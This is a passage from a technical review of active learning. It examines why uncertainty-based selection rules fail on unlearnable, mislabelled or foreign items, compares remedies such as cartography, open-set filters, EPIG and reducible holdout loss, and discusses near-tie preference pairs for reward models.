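On ANLI, replacing the easy pairs with hard ones raised accuracy by 2.3 points to 39.11%, not far above the 33% that guessing would give. The paper concludes more broadly that harder training data is better for harder test sets, as long as the impossible pairs are left out. It bases this on an average of 54.5% over ANLI and WANLI for the medium and hard mixture. But the two scores behind that figure, 39.11 and 63.56, average 51.3, which is lower than the 52.6 for the easy and medium mixture. The corrected average doesn't support the broader conclusion, so only the ANLI result remains.

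The results for the mixture of hard and impossible pairs mainly reflect a breakdown in training. Models trained on it never rose above chance on the validation data, and their 45.9% accuracy on WANLI is close to what a model would get by answering "neutral" every time. Training broke down in a similar way on WinoGrande when the training set contained only its most ambiguous items.

Adding impossible pairs to the other three buckets lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on SNLI, 3.6 on WANLI and 2.0 on MNLI, and raised it by 0.6 on ANLI. If the 1,000 impossible pairs had simply taught the model nothing, it should have done about as well as one trained on 3,000 good pairs. In the single-source runs, accuracy on SNLI rose only a little between 500 and 4,000 labels, so losing 1,000 labels should have lowered accuracy by much less than 5.9 points. The impossible pairs therefore seem to have made the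 model worse, at least when they made up a quarter of the training set. This is stronger evidence against them than the removal test, where the differences were much smaller.

Snijders and colleagues also mapped the test sets, which let them score each rule separately on test items of different difficulty. These are the results across all four test sets, again before and after removal.

| Test items | Random | Dropout entropy | BALD |
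|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.8 → 91.0 | 89.1 → 89.8 | 88.0 → 91.8 |
| Medium | 68.1 → 69.3 | 67.6 → 70.5 | 66.8 → 70.0 |
| Hard | 42.4 → 42.3 | 45.3 → 46.5 | 44.1 → 43.6 |
| Impossible | 15.3 → 14.4 | 18.8 → 17.7 | 17.1 → 14.6 |

Before the removal, dropout entropy was 2.9 points better than random selection on hard test items and 1.7 points worse on easy ones. Some of the labels it used on difficult pairs must have helped the model learn, but losses on easier items offset this gain in the overall scores. The higher scores on impossible items are weaker evidence of learning, because many of those items probably have wrong labels, and a model that makes more random mistakes will match a wrong label more often.

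Snijders and colleagues list other possible reasons for the failure. RoBERTa-large may do so well when trained on randomly chosen items that a selection rule can add little, and a seed set of 500 may have been too large for the rules to show a clear advantage.

### Wrong labels scattered through the pool

The items taken out in a removal test may have several things wrong with them, but researchers who add errors themselves know what is wrong. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, added errors to three public datasets of numerical measurements: 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 telescope events. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher and used 100 random seeds per comparison.

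Uy set out to separate two ways wrong labels could hurt uncertainty-based selection. A rule that favours ambiguous items may collect more wrong labels, because those items are easier to mislabel. Or a wrong label may do more harm near the boundary between two classes, even if the rule collects no more wrong labels than random selection does.

The model was a logistic regression, which separates two classes with a weighted sum of the measurements. It began with 20 correct labels and received five at a time up to 120. The uncertainty rule chose the items closest to even odds. In one version of the noise, every label had the same chance ρ of being flipped. In the other, the chance depended on difficulty:

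q(x) = ρ + γ(d(x) − d̄), where d(x) = 1 − |2p(x) − 1|

Here p(x) is the probability that a separate model, a random forest, assigns to one of the classes. The difficulty d(x) is 1 when p(x) is 0.5 and 0 when p(x) is 0 or 1, and d̄ is its average over the pool. Uy set γ to keep every item's chance of a flipped label below 45%. For example, if ρ is 10% and d̄ is 0.2, an item with a difficulty of 1 has a 42% chance of a wrong label, and an item with a difficulty of 0 has a 2% chance. Both versions corrupt the same share of the pool on average.

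With clean labels, uncertainty selection beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), averaged over the learning curve. It still led on average on all three datasets under both kinds of noise, at rates up to 30%, the highest Uy tried. On the tumour data, difficulty-based noise cut the lead by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than uniform noise did at six of the eight noise rates. On the banknotes and the telescope events, the kind of noise made no reliable difference.

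Uy then raised the uniform noise until the uncertainty rule collected about as many wrong labels as it had under the difficulty-based noise, so any remaining difference should come from where the errors lay. Errors near the boundary did not do the predicted extra harm on any dataset. In two results on the telescope data, they did significantly less harm than scattered errors, by 1.4 and 1.9 points.

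The test had some weaknesses. Uy concentrated the errors near the forest's boundary, but logistic regression's boundary may lie elsewhere, so the "difficult" items may not be the ones the uncertainty rule selected. The results also depend on the measure. On clean telescope data, uncertainty selection finished 1.1 points ahead in balanced accuracy, but its detection rate for real signals was 9.2 points lower at a setting that allows 10% false alarms.

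More importantly for image questions and sentence pairs, flipped labels in a logistic regression represent only one kind of unlearnable item. If q is the chance of a flip, then

P(recorded "yes") = q + (1 − 2q) × P(true "yes")

If q is below one half, the recorded label is more likely to be "yes" than "no" exactly when the true label is. With enough data, noisy labels therefore lead to the same best classifier as clean ones. A logistic regression on 4 to 30 measurements is also not flexible enough to memorise single errors, so the correctly labelled items nearby have more influence on its predictions. New labels still make the model's predictions for similar items more certain, and the rule then selects other items.

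None of that holds for the word on the black car, whose label is correct but doesn't help the model. Uy's data had no items that required skills or knowledge the model lacked, and no groups of items whose scores stay high after labelling.

### Whole groups without a pattern

Khosla, Chew and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, added such groups to two image collections, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), so that 80% of the pool was unlearnable. They used black images with random labels, images in 100 solid colours with a random choice of three labels for each colour, or repeated images from one real class with random labels. A network started with 2,000 labels and received 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. The table gives its final accuracy in percent.

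| Collection | Planted items | Random | Least confidence | BALD | Core-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 41.1 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Black images | 38.3 | 32.9 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Solid colours | 32.7 | 39.5 | 35.6 | 47.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class with random labels | 32.1 | 27.0 | 31.7 | 40.3 |
| SVHN | None | 80.1 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 80.7 |
| SVHN | Black images | 80.4 | 75.8 | 84.7 | 87.0 |
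| SVHN | Solid colours | 71.5 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 86.6 |
| SVHN | Class with random labels | 53.9 | 30.0 | 43.1 | 65.5 |

On clean images, least confidence was already worse than random selection, by 2.2 points on SVHN and 2.8 on CIFAR-10, so the planted items account only for the increase in the gap. With a randomly labelled class, the gap grew to 23.9 points on SVHN but only to 5.1 on CIFAR-10.

Least confidence beat random selection when the planted items were solid colours, probably because solid colours get lower scores than black images. A network that has learned what it can about a colour splits its probability evenly among three labels, which gives a score of 0.67. For a black image, it splits its probability evenly among ten labels, which gives a score of 0.90. Real images with uncertain predictions can therefore outrank the colours more easily than they can outrank the black images.

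BALD coped with black images. These are all identical, so the network can quickly learn that their labels follow no pattern. BALD did much worse than random selection on SVHN's randomly labelled class, whose images look like ordinary data. Core-set selection beat random selection in all six noisy pools, but the planted items closely resemble one another, which favours this method.

Werner and colleagues planted noise on a smaller scale in their Honeypot dataset, which has two easily separated clusters with a noisy region between them, where the boundary is likely to fall. Entropy, least confidence, BALD and the rule that compares the top two answers all did badly on it. Uy's label errors were also concentrated near a boundary, but most labels there were still right, and the uncertainty rule kept its lead.

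Uncertainty selection helps when the difficult items are ones a model can learn. The simulations in *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (2024) used hard items marked by a weak, rare feature. Uncertainty selection found enough of these items for the network to learn the feature, but random selection did not.

### Failures that remained after a rule avoided bad items

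Selecting fewer unlearnable items does not always help. In *Sample Noise Impact on Active Learning*, Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) scattered 200 small clusters across a plane and gave half of them labels drawn at random from two classes. They then compared least confidence with an "informed" version, which takes the top probability from a model trained on all the data and subtracts the current model's top probability. An item therefore scores high only if the fully trained model gives one class a high probability.

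| | Random | Least confidence | Informed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy share of selected items | 50.3% | 38.9% | 10.1% |
| Average accuracy | 38.6% | 26.7% | 24.5% |

Least confidence selected fewer noisy items than random selection but still performed far worse. The informed version avoided most of the noise, but this did not improve performance. Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt attribute the failure to a lack of exploration, since both rules concentrated on a few clusters and left others unlabelled.

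The results on real data gave more support to the idea that unlearnable items cause the failure. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, least confidence averaged 46.2% and random selection 48.5%, while the informed version reached 50.8%. On the LDPA dataset, least confidence trailed random selection by 7.1 points, and the informed version did no better. The idea therefore fits the failure on CIFAR-100 but not the one on LDPA.

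Distribution shift can also make the rules fail. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) describes models that predict the formation energy of materials. On fluorine compounds, which differed strongly from the original training data, no uncertainty estimate, calibrated or not, beat random selection.

Estimates of label noise and model uncertainty tend to rise and fall together, according to *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), so comparing selection rules based on each is an unreliable way to isolate the effect of noise. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) avoids this problem by using small images for which the exact label probabilities are available. Selecting by true model uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as selecting by entropy for the same number of labels,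 and it also beat random selection. Label noise can therefore waste a large part of the label budget when items are selected by entropy, though the experiment did not test the effect of missing skills.

### What removing and planting items can each show

Removal tests use the faults that real datasets contain, in their real proportions. If a selection rule recovers relative to random selection after the removal, something among the removed items hurt its performance in that pool. The test cannot identify the cause, because the removed items differ from the rest in several ways and the remaining pool is smaller and easier. Snijders and colleagues compared only the full and filtered pools. Dropping a random quarter of the items would have shown how much of the change came from the smaller pool alone.

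Planted items have a known fault, and researchers can vary their number while keeping everything else the same. Such an experiment can show that a certain kind of item is enough to make a rule fail, but not that such items caused the failure on the image questions or the sentence pairs. In the pools of Khosla and colleagues, 80% of the items were noise, while the low corner of the map for image questions held 25% to 30% of the questions, and most of those probably had correct labels.

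An experiment could combine the strengths of both by changing the model instead of the data. Researchers could add questions about text in images to a pool of ordinary questions, varying their share from 5% to 50%, and run the same selection rules on two versions of a model, one with a text reader and one without. Both versions would get the same questions and labels, so only their ability to learn them would differ. If uncertainty-based selection did worse than random selection only for the model without a text reader, and the gap grew with the share of text questions, that would be direct evidence that unlearnable items cause the failure.

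## Ways to avoid buying unlearnable items

A data map shows which items a model fails to learn, but making one requires labels that a developer does not have when deciding what to label. As substitutes, researchers have tried labels bought in earlier rounds, the model's confidence, the similarity between items, and labels that the model simulates.

### Maps of the items already labelled

Zhang and Plank (2021), in *Cartography Active Learning*, map only the labelled items and train a classifier to guess where the unlabelled ones would fall. Each round has five steps:

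1. Train the main model on the labelled items and record each item's correctness across epochs.
2. Mark items with a correctness of 0.2 or less as "low" and the rest as "high".
3. Train a small classifier to predict this mark from the main network's internal representation of the item.
4. Run the classifier on the pool and send annotators the 50 items whose probability of being "high" is closest to 0.5.
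5. Reset both networks and repeat.

An item with a probability of 0.05 is probably hard to learn and one with 0.95 is probably easy, so the rule skips both. It is meant to select items near the border between the hard-to-learn and ambiguous regions.

Zhang and Plank tested the rule on AGNews (120,000 news articles in four topics) and TREC (5,452 questions in six types). They started with 1,000 labels on AGNews and 500 on TREC, and ran 30 rounds with five random seeds. Final accuracy was 81.1% on AGNews and 72.4% on TREC. In their significance test, which covers all 30 rounds, the rule beat random selection, least confidence, entropy, BALD and discriminative active learning on both datasets. In the text, they claim only that the rule is "competitive" with least confidence and entropy.

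These datasets are a weak test of whether the rule avoids wasted labels, because least confidence, entropy and BALD all beat random selection on them, leaving no failure for the rule to fix. Zhang and Plank report that their rule did better than the others in the early rounds, but their classifier was close to chance until the fifth or sixth round. The early lead therefore can't have come from an ability to recognise hard-to-learn items.

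They also chose the threshold of 0.2 by comparing final accuracies, which a real project could not do. Other thresholds lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.0 points on AGNews and 1.8 to 4.8 on TREC. The model trained on all of TREC reached only 63.4%, nine points below the one trained on 2,000 selected questions. TREC contains many questions with low gold-label confidence, so the unselected questions may have harmed the model, but the full-data run may also have just gone badly.

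The extra computation takes only 11 seconds a round for TREC and 62 for AGNews on one graphics processor. The larger drawback is that the classifier must be trained on examples of failure, so annotators have to label some unlearnable items first. If a fifth of the questions in the pool are about text in images, a random seed set of 500 contains about 100 of them. A group that makes up 1% of the pool would have about five items in the seed set, probably too few for the classifier to learn from.

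The classifier may also reject useful items that resemble the failures. For example, "What colour is the word on the wall?" looks much like a reading question, but a model can answer it without reading the word.

### Filters for foreign inputs

Some pools contain items that don't belong to the task at all, such as photographs of pianos in a pool meant for a sports classifier. *Meta-Query-Net* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements of Google's image search in which 82% of results matched the query on average, and only 48% did for less popular subjects. Research on such pools is called open-set active learning. The annotator may mark an image as foreign instead of labeling it, and that mark can be used to train a filter, though not the classifier itself.

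Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning for Open-set Annotation*, trained a detector with one output for each wanted class and another for "unknown" images. They took the highest raw output for each pool image that the detector assigned to a wanted class. These values tend to differ between wanted and unknown images, so they fitted two overlapping bell curves to the values within each class and selected the images most likely to belong to the curve with the higher mean. Images that annotators marked as unknown helped retrain the detector, while a separate classifier trained only on the wanted images.

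In one test on CIFAR-10, two classes were wanted and the other eight were foreign. After a seed set of 100, about 9,900 wanted images remained among 40,000 foreign ones, so random selection would use about 80% of its labels on foreign images. By the tenth batch of 1,500, the filter had found 96.7% of the wanted images, which implies that roughly 35% of the 15,000 labels went to foreign ones. At least 34% was unavoidable because there were fewer wanted images than labels. Only 20% of the tenth batch was wanted because few wanted images were left by then.

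Ning and colleagues found that an uncertainty rule and BALD usually gave lower accuracy than random selection across all their datasets. They suggest that both rules favoured foreign images.

The filter selects the images it rates most likely to belong to the wanted classes, but many of those are easy, a drawback Park and colleagues call the purity-informativeness dilemma. They varied the share of foreign images in the pool, and the table shows final accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100, with 40 wanted classes. CCAL is an earlier method that prioritizes avoiding foreign images.

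| Rule | 10% foreign | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.9 | 59.7 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| Least confidence | 62.8 | 60.2 | 53.7 | 45.4 |
| Core-set | 63.8 | 62.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| CCAL | 61.2 | 61.2 | 56.7 | 50.2 |
| Meta-Query-Net | 66.4 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 52.8 |

Least confidence beats random selection by 2.0 points when 10% of the pool is foreign and loses by 2.0 when 60% is. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, its lead also turns into a deficit between 20% and 40%. The foreign images never entered the classifier's training set, so they could do harm only by wasting labels, and that was enough to make an uncertainty rule do worse than random selection once the pool held enough of them. The hard-to-learn corner of the image-question map held 25% to 30% of its questions, which is around the level where the lead disappears here, though a difficult question is quite different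 from a foreign image.

CCAL shows the opposite pattern, doing worse than least confidence at 10% and better at 60%, so a strict filter lowers accuracy when there is little to filter out. The filter presumably discards wanted images that look unusual, which are often the ones worth labelling.

Meta-Query-Net learns a balance between purity and informativeness as labelling proceeds. It gives each image one score for purity (how likely the image is to be wanted) and another for how informative it should be, and a small network combines them. Each new batch of labels trains that network to rank wanted images by the classifier's current loss (its penalty for giving the recorded label a low probability) and to put foreign images last. The network's weights cannot be negative, so an image that scores higher on both measures always ranks higher. Removing that restriction lowered results on CIFAR-10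 by 6 to 8 points. The network gave more weight to informativeness as the rounds went on, and more weight to purity in pools with more foreign images.

The paper's headline improvement of 20.14% is a relative gain over the worst method on ImageNet with 60% foreign images. The gain over the second-best method in that test was only 2.4%.

Marking an image as foreign may also take more or less work than labelling a wanted one. On CIFAR-10 with 40% foreign images, Park and colleagues varied the budget used by each mark from half a label to four labels. As marks used more of the budget, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 80.1% with least confidence, from 92.5% to 87.4% with Meta-Query-Net, and only from 90.3% to 87.3% with CCAL. When marks use a lot of the budget, most of the benefit comes from avoiding foreign images.

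None of this would stop a rule from picking the question about the word on the black car. An annotator would answer it without hesitation, so the filter would get no mark to learn from. Meta-Query-Net could make matters worse, because it treats a high loss on a wanted item as a sign of value, and a model that cannot read has a high loss on every reading question. Zhang and Plank's classifier avoids this problem because it learns from the model's failures instead of the annotator's judgement.

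### The middle of the uncertainty ranking

The easiest change to an uncertainty rule is to skip the items the model is most uncertain about. Ayllon, Castellanos and Ríos-Vila (2026) tried this in *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning*, using models that convert images of sheet music into symbols. They trained the models on synthetic scores, selected between 10 and 100 real images at once, and fine-tuned on those. They measured an image's uncertainty as one minus the average probability of the model's predicted symbols.

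One study compared selecting images from five places in an uncertainty ranking: the most uncertain, the least uncertain, and those closest to the mean, the first quartile (Q1) or the third quartile (Q3). Three quarters of the pool is less uncertain than Q3. On five collections of single staves, selecting images near Q3 or the mean gave the fewest errors. On two collections of full pages, images near Q1 did best, although the paper's conclusion gives Q3 as the best choice there too. Selecting from either end of the ranking did about as well as random selection or worse.

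Ayllon and colleagues also tried ranking images by the model's actual error, which requires the correct transcriptions. Selecting the images with the most errors worked worse than selecting those with the least confident predictions, especially when few images could be labeled. The error rate was 7 to 10 percentage points higher with budgets of 10 to 50 images, but only 1.6 points higher with 100.

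They attribute the poor results at both ends to outliers, but they did not report inspecting the selected images. Redundancy could also be a cause, since a rule that selects all its images in a single round cannot adjust after choosing many similar ones. The results for each criterion also came from one fine-tuning run per budget and collection, while the random baseline was an average of ten.

The method needs no extra computation, but a developer has to know how much of the ranking to skip. The best part of the ranking to select from differed between staves and full pages, and finding it requires labels. How well selecting near the third quartile (Q3) works also depends on what is in the pool. If 25% to 30% of the pool is unlearnable and fills the top of the ranking, the items near Q3 are inside that group or on its edge, and selecting near the mean might work better. In a cleaner pool,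 such as WinoGrande, the top of the ranking can contain many of the most useful items.

### Weighting by density

Density weighting, the remedy for lone outliers mentioned earlier, combines an item's uncertainty score, u(x), with its average similarity to the pool, s(x):

u(x) × s(x)^β

where the developer chooses β to set how much similarity counts. Here is an invented example with β = 1. The pool has 10,000 items, of which 2,000 are reading questions. Each of these has a similarity of 0.9 to the others in the group and 0.4 to everything else, so its average similarity is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

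| Item | Uncertainty | Average similarity | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with no recognisable content | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Word the model cannot read | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Colour of a bus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The weighting moves the unrecognisable image from second place to last but leaves the reading question first. Raising β would not help, because the reading question and the bus question have the same average similarity. The weighting may even raise the scores of items in a large group, since each has many close neighbours.

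Developers need to calculate the similarities only once if the representation stays fixed. But a pool of 400,000 items has about 80 billion pairs, so they would probably have to estimate the average similarity from a sample.

Density is also a poor guide to which rare items matter. Bickford Smith and colleagues object to filtering a pool by density before selection because a rare item may still share features with the inputs the model will be used on, which would make its label informative. They add that unrepresentative inputs can be surprisingly hard to identify by density when each input has many dimensions, as images do.

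### Predictive information gain

A selection rule can also ask how much an item's label would change the model's predictions elsewhere. The score that Bickford Smith and colleagues call expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, does this for a random target input x*, an input of the kind the model will have to handle:

EPIG(x) = E[ H(y* | x*) − H(y* | x*, x, y) ]

The first term is the entropy of the model's prediction for the target. The second is the entropy after the model has also learned label y for item x. The expectation averages over possible targets and the model's predicted distribution of labels for x, so the calculation needs no real label.

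*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces expected predictive information gain (EPIG) to MacKay, who introduced it in 1992 as mean marginal information gain. The paper also examines a variant that measures information about the model's parameters but discounts information irrelevant to a given test set. Both scores have the same purpose as Roy and McCallum's rule, which estimates how much a label would reduce future error. Their rule often requires updating the model for every possible label, whereas EPIG can be estimated from an ensemble's predictions.

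In the earlier pool of 1,000 yes/no items, BALD selected all 900 isolated items before any of the 100 that share a pattern, whereas EPIG puts the 100 useful items first. The label for an isolated item gives no information about any other item, so its EPIG for other targets is zero. For the 100, suppose the same half of the ensemble leans towards "yes" on all of them. One label then gives 0.046 bits about each of the other 99, or about 0.005 bits when averaged over targets from the whole pool, which is tiny but still above zero.

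EPIG gives less protection against a missing skill. Suppose that one of the earlier two members that cannot read gives "taxi" a probability of 0.95 on every car, while the other gives "police" 0.95. Like BALD, EPIG is calculated as if one of the members were right, so a label for one car appears to provide 0.55 bits about the word on the next. The score falls to zero only if the members' guesses about different cars are unrelated, which is hard to know in advance for a real ensemble. Developers could check by measuring how much labels for some reading questions improve predictions on others.

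Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared the scores on points scattered over a plane. With a pool of 100,000 points and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did far worse than random selection, and EPIG did well. Adding more points from the same distribution to the pool made BALD worse, because a larger pool contains more extreme points and BALD kept choosing them.

They then built a pool of handwritten digits in which only 1s and 7s mattered. The task was to tell those two apart, and annotators labelled the other eight digits "neither", so about 80% of the pool was irrelevant. Over 20 runs with a budget of 300 labels, EPIG beat both BALD and random selection, and its lead over BALD was larger than on pools where every digit mattered. EPIG still did well when the target inputs came from the pool itself, including the irrelevant digits.

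The test shows that EPIG avoids labels the task doesn't need, but those labels are still learnable, since a network can easily learn to label a 4 as "neither". It doesn't show what EPIG would do with questions that appear in the test set but that the model cannot learn to answer. Drawing targets from a pool full of reading questions would make EPIG treat such questions as relevant.

EPIG takes more computation than BALD. With K ensemble members and M target inputs, its computation grows with M × K, whereas BALD's grows only with K in classification. The largest set of image questions has 3,130 possible answers, so each pairing of an item with a target also has about 9.8 million combinations of answers. Bickford Smith and colleagues give a version that samples from these combinations instead of summing over all of them.

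For some newer models, a developer can measure the effect of a label more directly. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies the score to tabular foundation models, which read labelled rows of a table as part of their input. The developer adds an item with each possible label in turn and observes how the target predictions change, without retraining. The score is zero exactly when none of the labels changes the target predictions. This method does not need an ensemble, but the result still depends on how accurately the model captures the relationship between one item's label and another's.

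EPIG may also reject useful items because it measures the expected gain from one label at a time. If a skill takes thousands of examples to learn, the first might bring almost no gain, so EPIG would be unlikely to start selecting them. Items from rare groups can also score low if few of the sampled targets resemble them.

### Reducible holdout loss

The closest match to the idea of an unlearnable item comes from research on training speed. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, wanted to train only on items that would reduce a model's loss on held-out data. Trying each item in turn would be far too slow. They used the same kind of symmetry that makes BALD computable: what an item's label reveals about the held-out labels equals what the held-out labels reveal about the item's. This gives the score

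reducible loss = L(y | x; training so far) − L(y | x; held-out data)

where L is −log₂ of the probability given to the recorded label, which puts the result in bits. The first term comes from the model in training. The second comes from another model, trained only on held-out data, and estimates the loss that would remain however well the main model learned. These invented items show how the score works.

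| Item | Current model's probability | Holdout model's probability | Current loss | Holdout loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0.02 | 0.03 | 5.64 | 5.06 | 0.58 |
| Word neither model can read | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 0 |
| Already learnt | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| Useful | 0.20 | 0.85 | 2.32 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Ranking items by current loss would put the unreadable word first and the mislabeled item second. Ranking by reducible loss puts the useful item first by a wide margin, because training on held-out data helped the second model predict it.

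The score needs the item's recorded label, so a developer can use it to choose what to train on but not what to label. An earlier workshop paper, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues, 2021), explicitly connects this approach to active learning. Its score is predictive information gain with the known labels put in. When the labels are missing, the developer has to average over the model's guesses, which leads back to EPIG, which depends on those guesses.

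At each training step, Mindermann and colleagues drew a large random batch, scored its items, and trained on the top tenth. The table gives final accuracy in percent. The two CIFAR datasets have 10% wrong labels added, and Clothing-1M has over a million web images whose labels were already noisy. "Lowest holdout loss" uses only the second term, so it avoids difficult items but not ones the model has already learnt.

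| Selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Clothing-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 85 | 50 | 70 |
| Highest current loss | 28 | 4 | 65 |
| Lowest holdout loss | 62 | 43 | 48 |
| Reducible loss | 91 | 60 | 72 |

Choosing the items with the highest loss did very badly on the CIFAR data because it picked far more wrong labels than uniform selection did. Choosing those with the lowest holdout loss also did worse than uniform selection on all three datasets. Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt's informed rule similarly performed badly even though it avoided most of the noise. Avoiding unlearnable items is therefore not enough, and a rule also has to find items that are new to the model.

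The CIFAR comparison somewhat favours reducible loss. Each method trained on half of the dataset, but the holdout model learned from the other half, so reducible loss drew on twice as many labels. The Clothing-1M comparison is fairer because the other methods used the full training set and the holdout model reused a tenth of it. Reducible loss reached 69% accuracy there in 2 epochs, while uniform selection needed 30. Splitting the training data in two and using a model trained on each half to score the other gave similar speedups on smaller datasets.

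The holdout model requires extra computation, but it can be small and serve many training runs. The one for Clothing-1M was only 62% accurate, yet training both it and the main model took 2.7 times less computation than uniform selection needed to reach its best accuracy. Approximating the score to save computation changes how items are ranked. On handwritten digits, using all the simplifications reduced the score's correlation with a version that needs much more computation to 0.51.

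Using a small holdout model may also exclude items that only a larger model can learn. If the holdout model cannot read but the main model could learn to, the holdout loss on reading questions stays high, and those questions get low scores as if they were unlearnable. Rare items may also be selected too seldom. When Mindermann and colleagues took 80% of their training images from 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, the rule chose somewhat fewer images from the other 80 classes than uniform selection did. They warn that data about minority groups could be under-selected in the same way, and suggest training the holdout model on data in which every group is well represented.

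## Preference pairs whose label cannot be predicted

When two outputs for the same prompt are about equally good, an annotator's choice between them is nearly random. A reward model can learn that such a pair is a near tie, but it cannot learn to predict the choice. Entropy-based selection still ranks near ties above all other pairs.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each output has a reward, r, and the chance that an annotator prefers output A to output B is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

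P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Developers train the reward model by adjusting its rewards to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change them.

| Reward difference | Chance that the annotator prefers the better output | Entropy of the label |
|---|---|---|
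| 0 | 50.0% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.998 bits |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.84 bits |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.13 bits |

Ranking preference pairs from highest to lowest entropy is the same as ranking them from smallest to largest predicted reward difference. Entropy does not show whether the model has learned that two outputs are equally good or has not learned which is better.

A noisy label is not always a useless one. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features, such as length and accuracy. If p is the chance that the annotator prefers A, the information that one label gives about the weights is proportional to

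p(1 − p) × (difference in features)²

The selection rules in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) use a multi-feature version of this quantity. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds and 0.105 at a reward difference of 2, so if two pairs have the same difference in features, the near tie is more informative. For example, annotators might split evenly between a short, accurate answer and a long, friendly one. Although each choice is unpredictable, the choices together show how much accuracy people will give up for friendliness.

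The second factor falls to zero as the outputs become more alike, so a near tie can be worth labelling only if the two outputs clearly differ.

### Two identical outputs

If the two outputs are identical, the entropy of the predicted preference is at its maximum of 1 bit. Every member of an ensemble predicts a reward difference of exactly zero, so BALD, which measures disagreement between members, gives the pair a score of zero. Training on the label raises and lowers the reward of the same text by the same amount, so the label is wasted but the model is unchanged.

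Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a popular selection rule for robots has this useless pair as an optimum. In their setting, a person watches two possible movements of a robot and picks the better one, and the robot uses the answers to learn a reward function. The rule, volume removal, looks for questions whose answers should rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. With two options, its score is

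1 − p̄(A)² − p̄(B)²

where p̄ is the probability of each answer averaged over the candidates. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever both averages are one half. Two identical movements achieve this because every candidate gives even odds. A question on which half the candidates are sure of A and half are sure of B also scores 0.5, although its answer would eliminate half of them. Like dropout entropy, volume removal uses only the average prediction, so it cannot distinguish the two questions.

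Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best question usually stops at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the global one. The search can still end at questions nearly as uninformative as the global optimum. In their example, a robot can reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, speeds that nobody could tell apart.

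They instead maximise information gain, which is the BALD score with the candidate reward functions as the ensemble members. A pair of identical movements then gets the lowest possible score, and the calculation is no harder. They also let people answer "About Equal", and stop asking once the best remaining question costs more than its expected information is worth.

People in their user study found the new questions easier. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), asked each participant 15 questions from each method. Participants gave more wrong answers with volume removal, and learning was faster with information gain for both simulated and real users.

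These robots learn a small set of weights, so they can track many candidate reward functions. A reward model built on a language model has to approximate this with dropout or a small ensemble, so some of what it measures as disagreement may be label noise.

### Near ties, opposing views and wrong labels

A preference label may be hard to predict because the two responses are nearly tied, because annotators hold firm but opposing views about them, or because the recorded label is a mistake. A developer could distinguish these cases by showing the same pair to ten people and asking them again a week later. The figures below are invented.

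| Pair | First answers | People who change their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 5 for A, 5 for B | About 5 |
| Opposing views | 5 for A, 5 for B | 0 or 1 |
| Wrong label (B recorded) | 9 for A, 1 for B | 0 or 1 |

A developer with only one label per pair cannot make this check. A standard reward model also gives each output a single reward, whoever is reading it. When people hold firm but evenly split opinions, the model's best prediction is a reward difference of zero, the same as for a near tie. These cases need different remedies. Developers can drop a near tie or record it as a tie, and they can correct a wrong label. For opposing views, they would need to record who preferred what, or decide whose preference the model should follow.

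*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why annotators disagree. The researchers listed the causes they found in 100 random disagreements from each of two datasets. Three of them then classified another 50 from each dataset to check how well they agreed. Many disagreements came from lasting differences in taste. People often differed over how long an answer should be or how to format it, and for some creative requests, the choice between responses came down to personal preference. Refusals were another frequent cause, including cases where both outputs refused and differed only in how they refused.

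Near ties are probably common too. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that preference datasets contain incorrect and ambiguous labels, and that most pairs show only a weak preference. Developers often draw both outputs from the same fine-tuned model, which tends to produce answers of similar quality.

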